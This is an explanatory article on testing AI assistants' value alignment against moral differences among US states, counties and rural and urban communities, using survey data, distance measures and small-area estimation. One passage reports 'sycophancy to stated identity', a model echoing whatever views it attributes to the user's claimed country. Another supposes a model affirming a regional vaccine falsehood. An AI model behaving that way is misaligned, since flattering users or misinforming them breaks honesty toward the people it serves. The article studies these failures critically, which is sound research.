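# Regional and subcultural differences within one country as a test of AI value alignment

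## What does it mean to test an AI assistant against the regions of one country?

Testing an AI assistant against the regions of one country means comparing its answers with what people in each region think and do, or with the law they live under. People in the same country disagree about moral questions, partly along regional lines. Views may differ between states, between a farming county and a nearby city, or between religious communities in the same town, but assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude often use one model to answer everyone. A regional test is a test of value alignment, the degree to which an AI system's behaviour fits the values that people intend it to serve, so whoever runs it must first decide whose values those are.

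### How a language model comes to express values

An assistant runs on a language model, a program that learns to predict how a text continues. Developers train it on a very large body of writing, much of it from the internet. This writing is full of moral judgements, and a model that predicts it well will also reproduce them, even though nobody enters moral views by hand at this stage.

Prediction alone does not make a useful assistant, so developers add training on human feedback. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) describe the usual procedure in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*. Researchers have a model generate two responses to a prompt and ask a person (or, increasingly, another model) which is better. They use many such choices to build a reward function, a formula that scores any response, and adjust the model until its responses score higher. If the raters tend to prefer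 answers that treat spanking a child as wrong, the model will become more likely to give such answers, even if no one at the company made a decision about spanking.

Developers also write down the behaviour they want. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, publishes a long document that it calls a constitution. Claude uses it to produce training material, including sample conversations and rankings of possible responses. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has a comparable document called the Model Spec. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes it as a target for training and evaluation. OpenAI says it writes rules because models often work where there is "no one morally correct answer upon which everyone can agree", so even a more intelligent model would need someone to settle the trade-offs.

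Many people therefore shape the result. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) lists the internet users who wrote the training text, the crowdworkers who gave feedback, and the designers. These people need not resemble the population of any state, or of the country. OpenAI's researchers trained InstructGPT, an early model, on feedback. They acknowledged in 2022 that the procedure fitted the model to the preferences of "a specific group of people (mostly our labelers and researchers)" (quoted by Smart and colleagues).

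Few papers are that candid. Smart and colleagues read 94 research papers on value alignment and found that 79% neither defined nor described values, while 91% did not name any group of people whose values a model should follow. These percentages are uncertain. The papers date from 2016 to 2024 and all cite at least one of four well-known works, and the annotators agreed with each other only about 75% of the time on whether a paper defined values and 80% on whether it stated whose values it meant. Still, the annotators would have had to misread a large share of the papers for most of them to have actually named a group.

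"Human values" alone cannot direct an AI system. People value conflicting things, so almost no values are shared by everyone, and the values everyone could accept, such as justice or welfare, are too coarse to determine what a system should do. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) sets out this dilemma for humanity as a whole, but it holds within one country too. Nearly all parents want their children to be both safe and independent, but that agreement does not settle at what age a child may walk home alone.

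### Three possible targets

Suppose a mother asks an assistant whether her nine-year-old can walk home alone. Most families in her town allow it from the age of eight and think a parent who insists on driving is fussing. The law of her fictional state requires supervision until ten. In a national survey, the median answer for the right age is twelve. Depending on whether it follows the town's custom, the law or the survey, the assistant should tell her that it is fine now, that she must wait a year, or that she should wait three.

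Each answer is right by a different target, meaning the standard against which testers score an assistant:

- **Local norms** are views or practices that most people in a region or community hold and expect of one another. The expectation matters. If most families happen to let their children walk but nobody minds what the others do, the town has a habit and not a norm.
- **The law** means the rules in force where the user is. In a federal country these come from several levels of government, so one town can fall under national, state and municipal rules at once.
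- **Aggregate preferences** are the preferences of a whole population combined into one ranking or score by a stated rule. The rule belongs to the definition: the median gave twelve here, but the most common answer might have been ten.

The targets often agree. The town, the statute and the nation would all forbid a four-year-old from crossing a motorway alone, so a test made of such questions could not show which target an assistant follows.

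An assistant may also decline to pick. Under the October 2025 text of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), it should generally respond to moral questions with relevant context, "including laws, social norms, and varying cultural perspectives", and take no stance, except on fundamental violations of human rights such as slavery. The mother would then hear about the statute and the town's habits and decide for herself. OpenAI has since revised the document, though the August changes listed in its *Model Release Notes* (2026) do not mention this rule.

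Pluralistic alignment means designing a model to serve people with differing values instead of one averaged set of values. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) cites Sorensen and colleagues, who divide it into Overton, steerable and distributional pluralism. An Overton-pluralist model lays out the range of reasonable answers, similar to the approach in OpenAI's rule. A steerable model can take on a particular group's outlook on request. A distributional model gives each answer about as often as the population does, and a survey can check this version most directly.

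### Measuring how far a model is from a population

A group's opinion distribution is the share of its members who choose each answer to a survey question. To get one for a model, Santurkar and colleagues gave the model multiple-choice questions from Pew Research surveys and recorded the probability it assigned to each answer. When the prompt contains no information about the user or place, the result is the model's default answer.

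They then measured how much two distributions differ using the Wasserstein distance, which is how far one distribution must shift along the answer scale to match the other. In their example, every person surveyed answers "A great deal" on a four-point scale that ends in "Not at all". One model always answers "A fair amount", the next option along, and another always answers "Not at all". Both models are equally wrong under a measure that only counts mismatches, but the Wasserstein distance is 1 for the first model and 3 for the second.

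For numbered answers the calculation is short. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) gives it for a ten-point scale, and for a scale with *N* answers it reads:

$$W(P,Q)=\sum_{k=1}^{N-1}\left|F_P(k)-F_Q(k)\right|$$

Here *F*(*k*) is the running total, the share of the group that chose answer *k* or any answer before it. Take a region that splits 40, 30, 20 and 10% over four answers, and a model that splits 10, 20, 30 and 40%. After each of the first three answers, the running totals are 40, 70 and 90% for the region and 10, 30 and 60% for the model. The gaps of 30, 40 and 30 points add up to 100, so the model's answers would have to move one step on average to match the region's. Santurkar and colleagues divide this distance by its maximum, *N* − 1, subtract the result from 1 and average over all questions. Their alignment score runs from 0 to 1, and this model would get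 0.67 on this question.

For questions whose answers have no particular order, such as a choice between parties, *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) uses total variation distance, which is the share of answers that would have to change, regardless of how far. On a yes/no question, both measures equal the difference between the two percentages answering yes.

### Why a national match can hide regional errors

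In a hypothetical country of two states with equal populations, 70% of State A and 30% of State B answer yes to a yes/no question, so the national figure is 50%. The table compares four models that know which state a user lives in.

| Model | Yes in State A | Yes in State B | Yes nationally | National error | Average state error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same answer everywhere | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 points | 20 points |
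| States swapped | 30% | 70% | 50% | 0 points | 40 points |
| Partly adapted | 65% | 45% | 55% | 5 points | 10 points |
| Full match | 70% | 30% | 50% | 0 points | 0 points |

The uniform model matches the nation exactly but is off by 20 points in each state. The model that swaps the two states also matches the nation exactly, though it is wrong about both. A national score measures only the average of the two states, so it doesn't detect errors that cancel out. It can also rank models incorrectly. The partly adapted model has the worst national score of the four, but it matches the individual states better than two of the others do.

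Something similar happens with real models and whole countries. Researchers scored five models on *DiverValue-Bench* (2025), a benchmark of human values, and sorted the results by the users' country of birth. Depending on the model, alignment was 83 to 95% for users born in Portugal and 0 to 6% for those born in Honduras. The Honduran figures would fit a sample of only eighteen cases, so they are weak evidence about Hondurans, but a single overall score would have hidden the spread between countries.

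Johnson, Reddick and Smith (2025), in *Towards A Cultural Intelligence and Values Inference Quality Benchmark*, conclude that a national benchmark is the wrong goal for a country as varied as the United States. They plan one for a single community, Black Americans, and have published a design but no results. Under their scoring rule, a model earns the share of respondents who chose the same answer as it did. In State A, a model that always answers yes would earn 0.70, while a model that answers yes seven times in ten would average 0.58. The Wasserstein-based alignment score of Santurkar and colleagues reverses the order, giving 0.70 to the model that always answers yes and a perfect 1 to the other. A tester therefore has to decide whether an assistant should voice the majority's view or reproduce the split. If it reproduces the split, three users in ten would receive the minority view whatever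 they themselves believe, because each user gets only one answer.

### What a comparison within one country holds fixed

Most tests of cultural alignment compare countries, which differ in many ways at once. The regions of one country share a national government and national laws, and often a language and much of their media. Language is the most useful of these to hold constant, because changing the language of a prompt changes a model's answers by itself. In *The Alignment Veto* (2025), researchers asked models about 14 Arabic-speaking countries. Switching the prompts from English to Arabic shrank the spread between countries by 34% or 16%, depending on how the questions were put. In Arabic, two thirds of the questions got the same answer for all 14 countries, although human surveys show that the countries differ. Models' political midpoint also moves with the language of the prompt, but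 *Clash of Languages* (2026) reports no detectable link between that movement and the values that speakers of the language express in the World Values Survey. The test covered only 16 languages, so it could easily have missed a link.

Comparing Ohio with Vermont in English avoids this problem, but comparing Flanders with Wallonia does not. Regions that share a language still differ in state law, religion, income, age, local news, and probably in how much of the training text comes from them. If a model does worse on one region, we can't tell from the comparison alone which of these differences is responsible.

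Differences between regions are also smaller than those between countries, which makes the test harder. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026) found that models adjusted best to countries far from the English-speaking default, such as India or China, and worst to Great Britain, Canada and the United States, where the needed correction was slight and selective. The paper did not study regions, but if models struggle to tell Canada from its neighbours, there is little reason to expect, without testing, that they can tell one American state from another.

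### Describing, adapting and endorsing

Regional variation in a model's answers can mean different things. The model *describes* a region's view when it reports that most parents in a county let nine-year-olds walk home alone, which a survey can confirm or refute. It *adapts* to the region when it changes its tone or advice to suit the place, for instance by warning a newcomer that the neighbours will find her overprotective. It *endorses* the region's view when it tells her that the neighbours are right.

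In one example from the OpenAI document, a user asks about the jirga, a traditional council of elders in parts of Afghanistan and Pakistan. The approved answer explains why communities value these councils and notes that some rulings have drawn criticism on human rights grounds. The rejected answer goes beyond description by adding that modern courts should probably replace the councils.

The wording of a test question determines whether it measures description, adaptation or endorsement. "What do most people in Ohio think about this?" tests description. "I live in Ohio; how do I raise this with my in-laws?" tests adaptation. "I live in Ohio; is this wrong?" comes closest to testing endorsement, but if the model's verdict changes when Ohio is replaced with Vermont, the model may just be agreeing with whoever it takes the user to be. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) calls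 this "sycophancy to stated identity" and describes a model whose answers followed the country users said they were from, whatever language they wrote in. Telling the model to pretend to belong to a group, as Santurkar and colleagues did in one of their methods, shows whether it can imitate the group, but not whether it would take the group's side.

A model has less room to endorse local views when regions disagree about facts. Suppose that 70% of State A believes that a vaccine causes a disease which it does not cause. A model that affirmed this falsehood in seven answers out of ten would match State A perfectly by the Wasserstein distance, but it would be misinforming people. The model may describe the belief and adapt how it explains the evidence to someone who holds it, but it should not treat the belief as correct because most people there hold it. OpenAI likewise wants factual questions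 answered from reliable evidence, and Anthropic, in *Claude's Constitution* (2026), asks for factual accuracy on politically sensitive topics. Many survey questions mix disagreements about facts with disagreements about values. People who oppose adding fluoride to the water supply may think that it is harmful, or they may think that a county has no business medicating its residents, and a "no" on a questionnaire does not show which reason they have.

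## How much do moral views differ between US states, and how is this measured?

On some moral questions, support differs by about 40 percentage points between the most and least supportive US states. PRRI, a nonprofit institute that surveys Americans on religion and values, interviewed 22,111 adults between February and December 2025, enough to give a separate figure for every state. The answers below come from PRRI's *Mapping Abortion Views Across the 50 States* (2026) and *Mapping Support for LGBTQ Rights Across the 50 States* (2026).

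| View | Lowest state | Highest state | US | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion should be legal in all or most cases | Utah, 36% | Vermont, 78% | 61% | 42 points |
| Same-sex couples should be able to marry legally | Mississippi, 47% | Massachusetts and Rhode Island, 85% | 65% | 38 points |
| Laws should protect LGBTQ people from discrimination | Arkansas, 53% | Massachusetts, 85% | 72% | 32 points |
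| Small businesses should not be able to refuse gay customers on religious grounds | West Virginia, 44% | Massachusetts, 72% | 59% | 28 points |
| Abortion should be illegal in all cases | Nevada, 2% | Arkansas, 21% | 8% | 19 points |

States differ least in their support for a total ban on abortion, which no more than about a fifth of residents want in any state. The range is narrow partly because the figures are near zero and have little room to fall. Some of the variation is also due to chance. If the true figure were 8% in every state, most samples of 160 people would still give figures between 3% and 13%. Arkansas is well outside that range, so the states do differ on this question.

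A state at one end of the table on one question may be in the middle on the next. Utah has the least support for legal abortion, but its support for same-sex marriage is only five points below the national figure, and its support for laws against discrimination, at 78%, is six points above. A language model that learned that Utah is conservative and shifted all its answers for the state in that direction would be wrong about discrimination laws.

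### How firm the state figures are

PRRI's margin of error is less than one point for the whole country but much wider for single states. Utah's figure comes from 213 people and Vermont's from 160, so each could be off by about eight points if PRRI's allowance for weighting is the same for states as for the country. Errors of that size would still leave a large gap between the two states, but they make the ranking unreliable.

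Three surveys each found a different state least supportive of legal abortion. Utah ranked last in 2025. A year earlier, PRRI found support at 44% in Utah and lowest in West Virginia, at 41%, according to Baptist News Global's *63% of Americans support legal abortion in nearly all situations*. Pew Research Center's *Americans’ views on abortion differ by state*, which uses a survey of 36,908 adults from 2023 and 2024, put Arkansas last at 41% and found Utah split almost evenly. Support in Wyoming was 54% in Pew's survey and 44% in PRRI's.

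Pew's and PRRI's national figures differ by only one point. ABC News' *Largest gap between Democrats and Republicans on abortion legality* (2026) reports a Pew poll that found 60% support for legal abortion. Opinion in Wyoming may have changed, but small samples alone could produce most of a ten-point difference. Small samples also widen the range between states, because a state is more likely to rank first or last if chance has made its figure more extreme. The true gap between the most and least supportive states is therefore probably somewhat less than 42 points.

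Disagreement between surveys limits what a regional test can detect. A model that put support in Wyoming at 54% would match Pew's figure exactly but differ from PRRI's by ten points. In smaller states, an error of that size could come from the survey as easily as from the model.

### Correcting a sample that does not resemble the state

A sample can also contain the wrong mix of people, and interviewing more of them does not help if the mix stays wrong. Suppose that 60% of the people in a state's sample are graduates, but only 30% of the state's residents are. Support for some policy is 70% among graduates and 40% among everyone else. The raw estimate gives graduates twice the influence they should have:

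$$0.6\times 70\%+0.4\times 40\%=58\%$$

Poststratification reweights the answers so that each group counts in proportion to its share of the local population:

$$0.3\times 70\%+0.7\times 40\%=49\%$$

The correction turns a clear majority into a slight minority. It matters for PRRI's figures too, because the institute weighted its sample to match the country and calculated separate weights for only ten states. In the other forty, the sample could include too many or too few graduates without anyone noticing.

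With one trait and two groups this is simple. Opinions depend on several traits at once, though, and the groups soon become too small to use. Hoover and Dehghani (2019), in *The Big, the Bad, and the Ugly*, recommend a method that pollsters already use widely, multilevel regression and poststratification. It works like this:

1. Researchers choose traits that go with the answer and that the census also records, such as sex, age and education.
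2. They combine the traits into cells, such as women under 30 with a degree. Two sexes, four age groups and four levels of education make 32 cells per state, or 1,632 for the 50 states and the District of Columbia. A survey of PRRI's size would have about 14 people per cell on average, and many cells would have none.
3. They fit a multilevel regression, a statistical model that predicts each answer from the person's traits and state together. To estimate what young women with degrees in Wyoming think, it uses young women with degrees elsewhere as well as other people in Wyoming.
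4. They use the model to predict the level of support in every cell, including the empty ones.
5. They weight each prediction by the number of people in that cell according to the census, and add up the results for each state.

In symbols, if *N* is the number of residents in cell *j* of state *s* and *ŷ* is the predicted support there, the state's estimate is

$$\hat{y}_s=\frac{\sum_j N_{js}\,\hat{y}_{js}}{\sum_j N_{js}}$$

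Step 5 produced the 49% figure above. Step 3 lets the method work with small samples, but it can also make the method miss real local differences.

### How smoothing hides unusual places

The regression treats a place with few respondents cautiously. It pulls the local average towards what it would expect of similar people elsewhere, and it pulls harder the fewer respondents there are. Statisticians call this partial pooling. In its simplest form, the estimate for a county with *n* respondents is

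$$\text{estimate}=\frac{n}{n+k}\times\text{local average}+\frac{k}{n+k}\times\text{expected average}$$

The number *k* is the variance of answers within counties divided by the variance between counties. For a yes/no question where counties typically differ from the average by about nine percentage points, *k* is roughly 30.

Suppose 80% of a county's residents support something, but the model predicts 50%. If ten residents answered the survey and eight said yes, the estimate is 57.5%, because the local answers get only a quarter of the weight. With 300 respondents and the same 80% saying yes, the estimate would be 77%.

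This caution improves the estimates for most counties, since eight out of ten is weak evidence and the truth is usually nearer to the average. The method does worst in unusual places with few respondents, such as a small university town in farming country or a county where one religious community predominates. Adding traits helps if they capture what makes the place unusual, so a model that includes religion will do better on that county than one that uses only age and education. But the smoothed estimates alone don't show how much local difference has been lost.

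Using these estimates as the answer key for an AI system creates another problem. In a county with few respondents, the estimate is largely a prediction from the residents' demographic traits. A language model with only demographic information about the county could make the same prediction and score well, even if that prediction were wrong about the people who live there.

### County maps of moral foundations

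Questions about abortion or marriage record opinions on policy. Moral foundations theory tries to get at what lies beneath them. It holds that people judge right and wrong mainly by quick intuitions, which evolved in response to recurring problems of living together, and that these fall into five groups:

- **Care** is concern for the weak and vulnerable.
- **Fairness** covers justice, equality and getting what one deserves.
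- **Loyalty** is attachment to one's family, country or group.
- **Authority** is respect for hierarchy and tradition.
- **Purity** covers physical and spiritual cleanliness, and a sense that some things are sacred.

Two people can oppose the same practice for different reasons, one because it hurts someone and the other because it seems degrading. Moral foundations theory has rivals, and some of its supporters would add liberty as a sixth foundation.

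The county maps are based on a questionnaire that asks how much people care about each of the five. Between 2012 and 2018, 106,465 people in the United States completed it on YourMorals.org, a research website. *Moral Values Predict County-Level COVID-19 Vaccination Rates in the United States* (Reimer, Atari and colleagues, 2022) used estimates based on these answers for 3,106 counties. The counties averaged about 34 respondents each, and many had far fewer, so the researchers who built the estimates used a version of the method above. They also smoothed the map by pulling the estimates for neighbouring counties towards each other.

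All the respondents were volunteers. People who seek out a website about morality and answer a long questionnaire are unlikely to be typical of their county, and poststratification can only correct for the traits it includes. In the earlier example, the correction assumed that the non-graduates in the sample thought like the state's other non-graduates. If support was 40% among the non-graduate volunteers but 30% among non-graduates generally, the true figure for the state would be 42%. The corrected estimate would still be 49%, and adding more volunteers of the same kind would make it look more precise without correcting the error.

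The map's developers compared their estimate of how conservative each county was with the Republican share of its 2016 vote and found a correlation of 0.63 (1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship). That is reasonable for a volunteer sample, although it leaves about 60% of the variation in the vote unexplained. The comparison tests only the map's political estimates, and no election or census would show whether its estimates of Purity are right.

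By these estimates, counties differ very little. On a six-point scale, the standard deviation of the county averages (roughly how far a typical county is from the mean) is 0.05 for Care and 0.21 for Purity, the foundation that varies most. Smoothing makes counties look more alike than they are, so the real differences are probably larger. The maps for different foundations also look similar, with a correlation of 0.94 between the county averages for Authority and Purity. The foundations may really vary together that closely, but some of the similarity could come from predicting all five with the same traits and smoothing them the same way.

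It is also hard to test an AI system against the exact county estimates, because Reimer and colleagues did not release them with their data. They thought that influence campaigns could use the estimates to target people, so they published artificial figures that keep the statistical relationships but do not link a county to its residents' moral views.

### How strictly states enforce their norms

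Surveys of this kind ask people what they think but not what they expect of each other, which is also part of a local norm. Harrington and Gelfand tried to measure these expectations in *Tightness–looseness across the 50 united states* (2014). They call a society tight if it has many strongly enforced rules and little tolerance for people who break them, and loose if it has fewer such rules and more tolerance. Their index combines nine indicators for each state.

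| Indicator | What it records |
|---|---|
| Whether schools may legally use corporal punishment | Law |
| Share of pupils whom schools hit or punish | Official practice |
| Rate of executions, 1976–2011 | Official practice |
| Severity of punishment for marijuana offences | Law |
| Share of counties that are "dry", restricting the sale of alcohol | Law |
| Whether same-sex civil unions are legal | Law |
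| Religiosity | Residents |
| Share of residents with no religion | Residents |
| Share of residents born abroad | Residents |

Harrington and Gelfand put all nine indicators on a common scale, reversed some so that higher always meant tighter, and averaged them. An average state scores 50, and each 20 points above that means one standard deviation tighter across the indicators. Mississippi scored highest at 78.9, followed by Alabama at 75.5, with Arkansas and Oklahoma tied at 75.0. California scored lowest at 27.4, followed by Oregon and Washington. The South averaged 63, the Midwest 51, and the West and the Northeast about 40 each.

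Six of the index's nine indicators describe what governments do. Four are laws, and the other two depend on laws, since a state without a death penalty executes nobody. A high score could therefore mean that residents hold each other to strict standards or that the legislature passed strict statutes, and the two can differ. The indicator for civil unions no longer distinguishes between states because the Supreme Court legalized same-sex marriage nationwide in 2015, but support for same-sex marriage still ranges from 47% in Mississippi to 85% in Massachusetts. An index that mixes norms with laws is unsuitable for testing which of them an assistant follows.

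The index does track what residents want. Harrington and Gelfand found that people in tighter states were more in favour of restricting the media (a correlation of 0.68) and of using any force necessary to maintain law and order (0.65). But tightness also had a correlation of 0.72 with conservative politics, so the index may not measure anything beyond conservatism. Harrington and Gelfand reply that conservatism is a set of beliefs a person holds, while tightness is a feature of the society around them, which people encounter whatever they believe. That distinction is sensible, but an index made largely of statutes cannot measure it. Doing so would require asking people what they expect of their neighbours and what happens to those who ignore those expectations.

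The index can also miss strictness that doesn't come from state government. If a congregation enforces rules that the state does not, only the religion indicators might reflect it. Utah, which has a large Latter-day Saint population and low support for abortion, scores 49.7, almost exactly average.

They argue that states differ because danger makes strict norms useful, since people under threat need to coordinate. Tighter states do have more deaths from storms and floods (a correlation of 0.76) and more poverty (0.67). But many of the tight states are neighbours in the South and share a history, a religious tradition and a climate, so a comparison of 50 states cannot show which of these matters. *Moral concerns across the United States* tested several other explanations, including disease, urbanisation and social class, against the five moral foundations, and concluded that none accounted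 well for the differences between states.

### Why people can differ a lot while states differ little

Knowing that Americans disagree strongly about abortion tells us nothing about how much of the disagreement follows state lines. If half the people in every state were for it and half against, the country would be as divided as possible and all the states would be identical. To separate the two, researchers split the variance, a measure of how much answers differ, into a part within states and a part between them. For a yes/no question,

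$$\underbrace{p(1-p)}_{\text{total}}=\underbrace{\sum_s w_s\,p_s(1-p_s)}_{\text{within states}}+\underbrace{\sum_s w_s\,(p_s-p)^2}_{\text{between states}}$$

where *p* is the national share answering yes, *p*ₛ is the share in state *s*, and *w*ₛ is that state's share of the population. In the hypothetical country of two equal states that answered yes at 70% and 30%, the total is 0.25, of which 0.21 is within states and 0.04 between them. A gap of 40 points between the states thus accounts for only 16% of the variance.

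Real states account for less of the variance, because most of them lie near the middle. In PRRI's figures on legal abortion, differences between states account for about 4% of the variance if each state counts equally. Weighting states by population would lower that share, since the largest ones are fairly close to the national average. The same calculation for party gives about 15%, with 86% of Democrats and 38% of Republicans favouring legal abortion.

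Views on abortion overlap a good deal even between Utah and Vermont, the two states at opposite ends of the range. A Utahn and a Vermonter chosen at random would disagree 58% of the time, compared with 46% for two Utahns.

A person's state is a poor guide to their opinion. Someone who guessed that every American wants abortion to be legal in all or most cases would be right 61% of the time. Knowing each person's state would change the guess only in places such as Utah and West Virginia, where more people oppose legal abortion than support it, and would raise accuracy by less than one percentage point. Knowing each person's party would raise it by about seven points.

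These numbers can support opposite conclusions about regional culture, and the same argument arises over countries. One view is that if nearly all the variation is among people in the same place, it makes little sense to speak of a state's or a nation's values. The other is that individual differences largely cancel out in a population average, so even a small difference between averages can matter for each place as a whole. For example, Vermont and Utah would vote very differently in a referendum on abortion, even though their residents' views overlap.

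The county estimates support the second view. Average Purity scores barely differ between counties, but counties with higher averages had markedly lower COVID-19 vaccination rates in September 2021, with a correlation of −0.71. Reimer and colleagues explained 54% of the variation in vaccination between counties using age, barriers to vaccination and past votes, and 64% when they added the moral foundations. The extra ten points suggest that the moral averages contain some information that votes do not, though smoothed estimates from volunteers are a weak basis for saying which foundation is responsible. Loyalty was associated with higher vaccination when the model included all five foundations, but had no clear relationship with vaccination when it was the only foundation included.

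Percentages of variance are easy to misread here because they may describe differences among places or among people. Harrington and Gelfand found that the four census regions accounted for 64% of the variance in tightness, but that is variance among 50 state scores, which leaves out every difference between people in the same state. The 4% for abortion includes those differences, so the two percentages are not interchangeable. Researchers testing an assistant need the measure based on places if they want to know whether it matches a state's opinion distribution, and the one based on people if they want to know how well it can guess what one user thinks.

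A relationship that holds among individuals can reverse among counties. Americans over 65 were more likely than younger adults to be vaccinated against COVID-19. But once Reimer and colleagues adjusted for barriers to vaccination, counties with more residents over 65 had slightly lower vaccination rates, because those counties also tended to be more conservative. Someone with only the county figures might have concluded that older people were avoiding the vaccine.

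## Do rural and urban people differ because of where they live or who they are?

Both explanations have some support. Rural areas tend to have older and whiter populations than cities, and older and white Americans are more conservative on average. But people of the same age, race, religion and income still differ somewhat in their politics depending on how far they live from a city.

The gaps between urban and rural residents are mostly smaller than those between the states at opposite extremes. In a September poll by Fox News (2026), 34% of urban residents approved of Donald Trump's performance as president, compared with 37% of suburban and 45% of rural residents. The margin of error is five points for both the urban and rural groups, so the true difference between them could be from about 4 to 18 points. Pew Research Center's *Urban, suburban and rural residents’ views on key social and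 political issues* (2018) is older but compares views on moral questions in more detail.

| View in 2018 | Urban | Rural | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| White people benefit from advantages that Black people do not have | 69% | 47% | 22 points |
| Feels warmly towards Trump | 19% | 40% | 21 points |
| Abortion should be legal in all or most cases | 61% | 46% | 15 points |
| Significant obstacles still make it harder for women to get ahead | 60% | 53% | 7 points |

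The size of a gap also depends on the survey question. The American Communities Project, which sorts US counties into types, found that urban and rural communities disagree much more about whether abortion is morally acceptable than about whether it should be legal. A test of an assistant that covered only the law would therefore understate the moral difference. Some topics may not divide people morally at all. The project's *How Views on Traditional Moral Issues Vary by Community* reports that most Americans in a 2025 Pew survey said contraceptives, marijuana and alcohol are not moral issues.

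### Separating composition from context

Regions may differ because different kinds of people live in them (a compositional explanation) or because the place itself influences its residents, for instance through what they hear from their neighbours (a contextual explanation).

Suppose that half the residents of a rural county go to church every week, but a quarter of a city's residents do. In the city, 80% of churchgoers and 40% of everyone else think gambling is wrong, or 50% overall. In the county, the figures are 85% and 45%, or 65% overall. If the city had the same share of churchgoers as the county, 60% of its residents would think gambling is wrong. The difference in churchgoing therefore accounts for ten points of the 15-point gap, and the other five remain between people with the same churchgoing habits.

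Regression makes this comparison for many traits at once. With a single trait, the model is

$$\text{opinion}=a+b\times\text{rural}+c\times\text{churchgoer}+\text{error}$$

where "rural" and "churchgoer" are each 1 for yes and 0 for no. Here *c* is 40 points, the difference between churchgoers and others in the same place, and *b* is the five points between similar people in different places. Together they reproduce the raw gap:

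$$15=\underbrace{5}_{b}+\underbrace{40\times(0.50-0.25)}_{\text{composition}}$$

*b* measures the effect of living in the county only if two assumptions hold. The controls, which include churchgoing, must cover every trait that affects the opinion and differs between the places, and the place must not affect the controls. If people who already disapprove of gambling tend to move to the county, *b* will be too large. If living in the county makes people more likely to attend church, some of the ten points attributed to composition are really an effect of the place.

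### What remains after individual controls

*The Urban–Rural Gulf in American Political Behavior* (Gimpel, Lovin and colleagues, 2020) uses regression to explain party identification, on a five-point scale from strong Democrat to strong Republican, among nearly 125,000 people whom Gallup interviewed between 2003 and 2018. It controls for sex, race, income, age, education, marriage, religion and religious observance. It also compares people only with others in the same state, so the results do not simply reflect differences between states such as Mississippi and Massachusetts.

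The study measured how urban a place is by its population density within ten miles and by its distance from the nearest city of at least 100,000 people. These measures can conflict. Casper, Wyoming, for example, is more than twice as dense as the median place in the sample, but it is 200 miles from Denver.

For an otherwise average person, the probability of being a strong Democrat fell from 36% in or beside a city to 24% at the greatest distance from one, while the probability of being a strong Republican rose from 21% to 32%. Between the least and most densely populated places, the probability of being a strong Democrat rose from 30% to 41%, and that of being a strong Republican fell from 26% to 18%.

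These figures compare extremes. About 95% of the sample lived within 105 miles of a city, and everyone in places with more than 10,000 people per square mile lived in or next to New York. The difference between an ordinary small town and an ordinary city would be smaller, although the controls did not remove the rural-urban difference.

Gimpel and colleagues suggest that distance reduces contact between rural and urban people, so their views drift apart. They also think that people in a small town keep meeting the same neighbours and belong to the same few institutions, which preserves traditional views, while the anonymity of a large city leaves more room for unconventional ones. Their data do not test either explanation. Shearer (2026), in *How urban, suburban and rural Americans engage in society*, offers little support for the second, having found that people in all three types of community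 take part in public life at broadly similar rates. This finding does not rule out the explanation, since people who participate equally could still encounter very different opinions.

### Why controlling for party may remove part of the effect

In Pew's 2018 study, the 15-point gap between urban and rural residents on abortion nearly disappeared when Pew compared urban Republicans with rural Republicans, and urban Democrats with rural Democrats. This suggests that rural residents oppose abortion more because more of them are Republicans.

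Other rural-urban gaps remained among people of the same party. Among Republicans, 71% in rural areas and 56% in urban areas said that legalizing same-sex marriage was bad for the country. Among Democrats, 65% in rural areas and 75% in urban areas said that newcomers from other countries strengthen American society. Party therefore explains some rural-urban differences much better than others.

The abortion result is compatible with the Gallup analysis because Pew controlled for party, which is what Gimpel and colleagues were trying to explain. If living in a small town makes someone more likely to become a Republican, and being a Republican makes them more likely to oppose abortion, then the town has affected their view of abortion, but controlling for party hides that effect.

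People's opinions can also influence which party they join. If everyone who supports legal abortion joined the Democrats and everyone who opposes it joined the Republicans, urban and rural members of each party would agree perfectly about it, even if the whole 15-point gap came from where people lived. A gap of zero within parties therefore does not show that place has no effect.

PRRI's *Americans’ Views on Abortion Legality in 2026* (2026) reports that 82% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans want abortion to be legal in all or most cases. If living in a remote place turned 10% of residents from Democrats into Republicans, and they took on the average views of their new party, support for legal abortion would fall by about 4.5 points. That is much smaller than the gap Pew found, so differences in who lives in each place probably explain most of the gap, unless place also affects abortion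 views in other ways.

The controls in the Gallup analysis do not avoid the problem either. Rural people earn less and spend fewer years in education than otherwise similar urban people, so adjusting for income and education may remove some of the effect of place. But some people choose where to live partly for reasons connected to their politics, which would make place look more influential than it is. Gimpel and colleagues say they cannot tell which bias is larger. Surveys that followed people before and after a move would be better evidence, although movers may be unusual too.

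### Universal and communal values

Questions about party and policy show that rural and urban people disagree, but not which moral concerns underlie the disagreement. *Moral Values and Voting* (Enke, 2020) distinguishes universalist values, which apply to everyone alike, from communal values, which depend on a relationship or group. For example, someone who discovers that their brother has committed fraud has a universalist reason to report him and a communal reason to protect him.

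Enke measures the balance with the moral foundations questionnaire, leaving out Purity because it does not fit either side:

$$\text{relative universalism}=\text{Care}+\text{Fairness}-\text{Loyalty}-\text{Authority}$$

In Enke's representative survey of 4,011 Americans, the score predicted whom people wanted to help. When Enke asked them to divide an imaginary $99 between their local firefighters and United Way Worldwide, a global charity, the more universalist respondents gave more to the charity. The score had essentially no correlation with altruism, and a high score does not mean that a person is more moral or more generous.

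People in sparsely populated areas tend to have more communal values, but the relationship is weak. Across counties in the same state, the correlation between density and relative universalism is only 0.11, so density explains about 1% of the variation. The true correlation may be higher, because the county scores come from the YourMorals.org volunteers, and the median county had just 17. But density, income, education, age, sex and religiosity together also explained only about 11% of the variation between people in the representative survey.

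The moral divide also exists within counties. With many other traits held constant, a person one standard deviation more universalist than another in the same county was about 12 percentage points less likely to have voted for Trump over Hillary Clinton in 2016.

Between 2008 and 2018, the volunteers' answers became more communal, especially in rural areas. Enke points out that people may have changed their minds or moved, but the website may also have begun to attract different people. The link with density is weak, so it would be a mistake to treat "rural" as another word for "communal".

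### Communities without a territory

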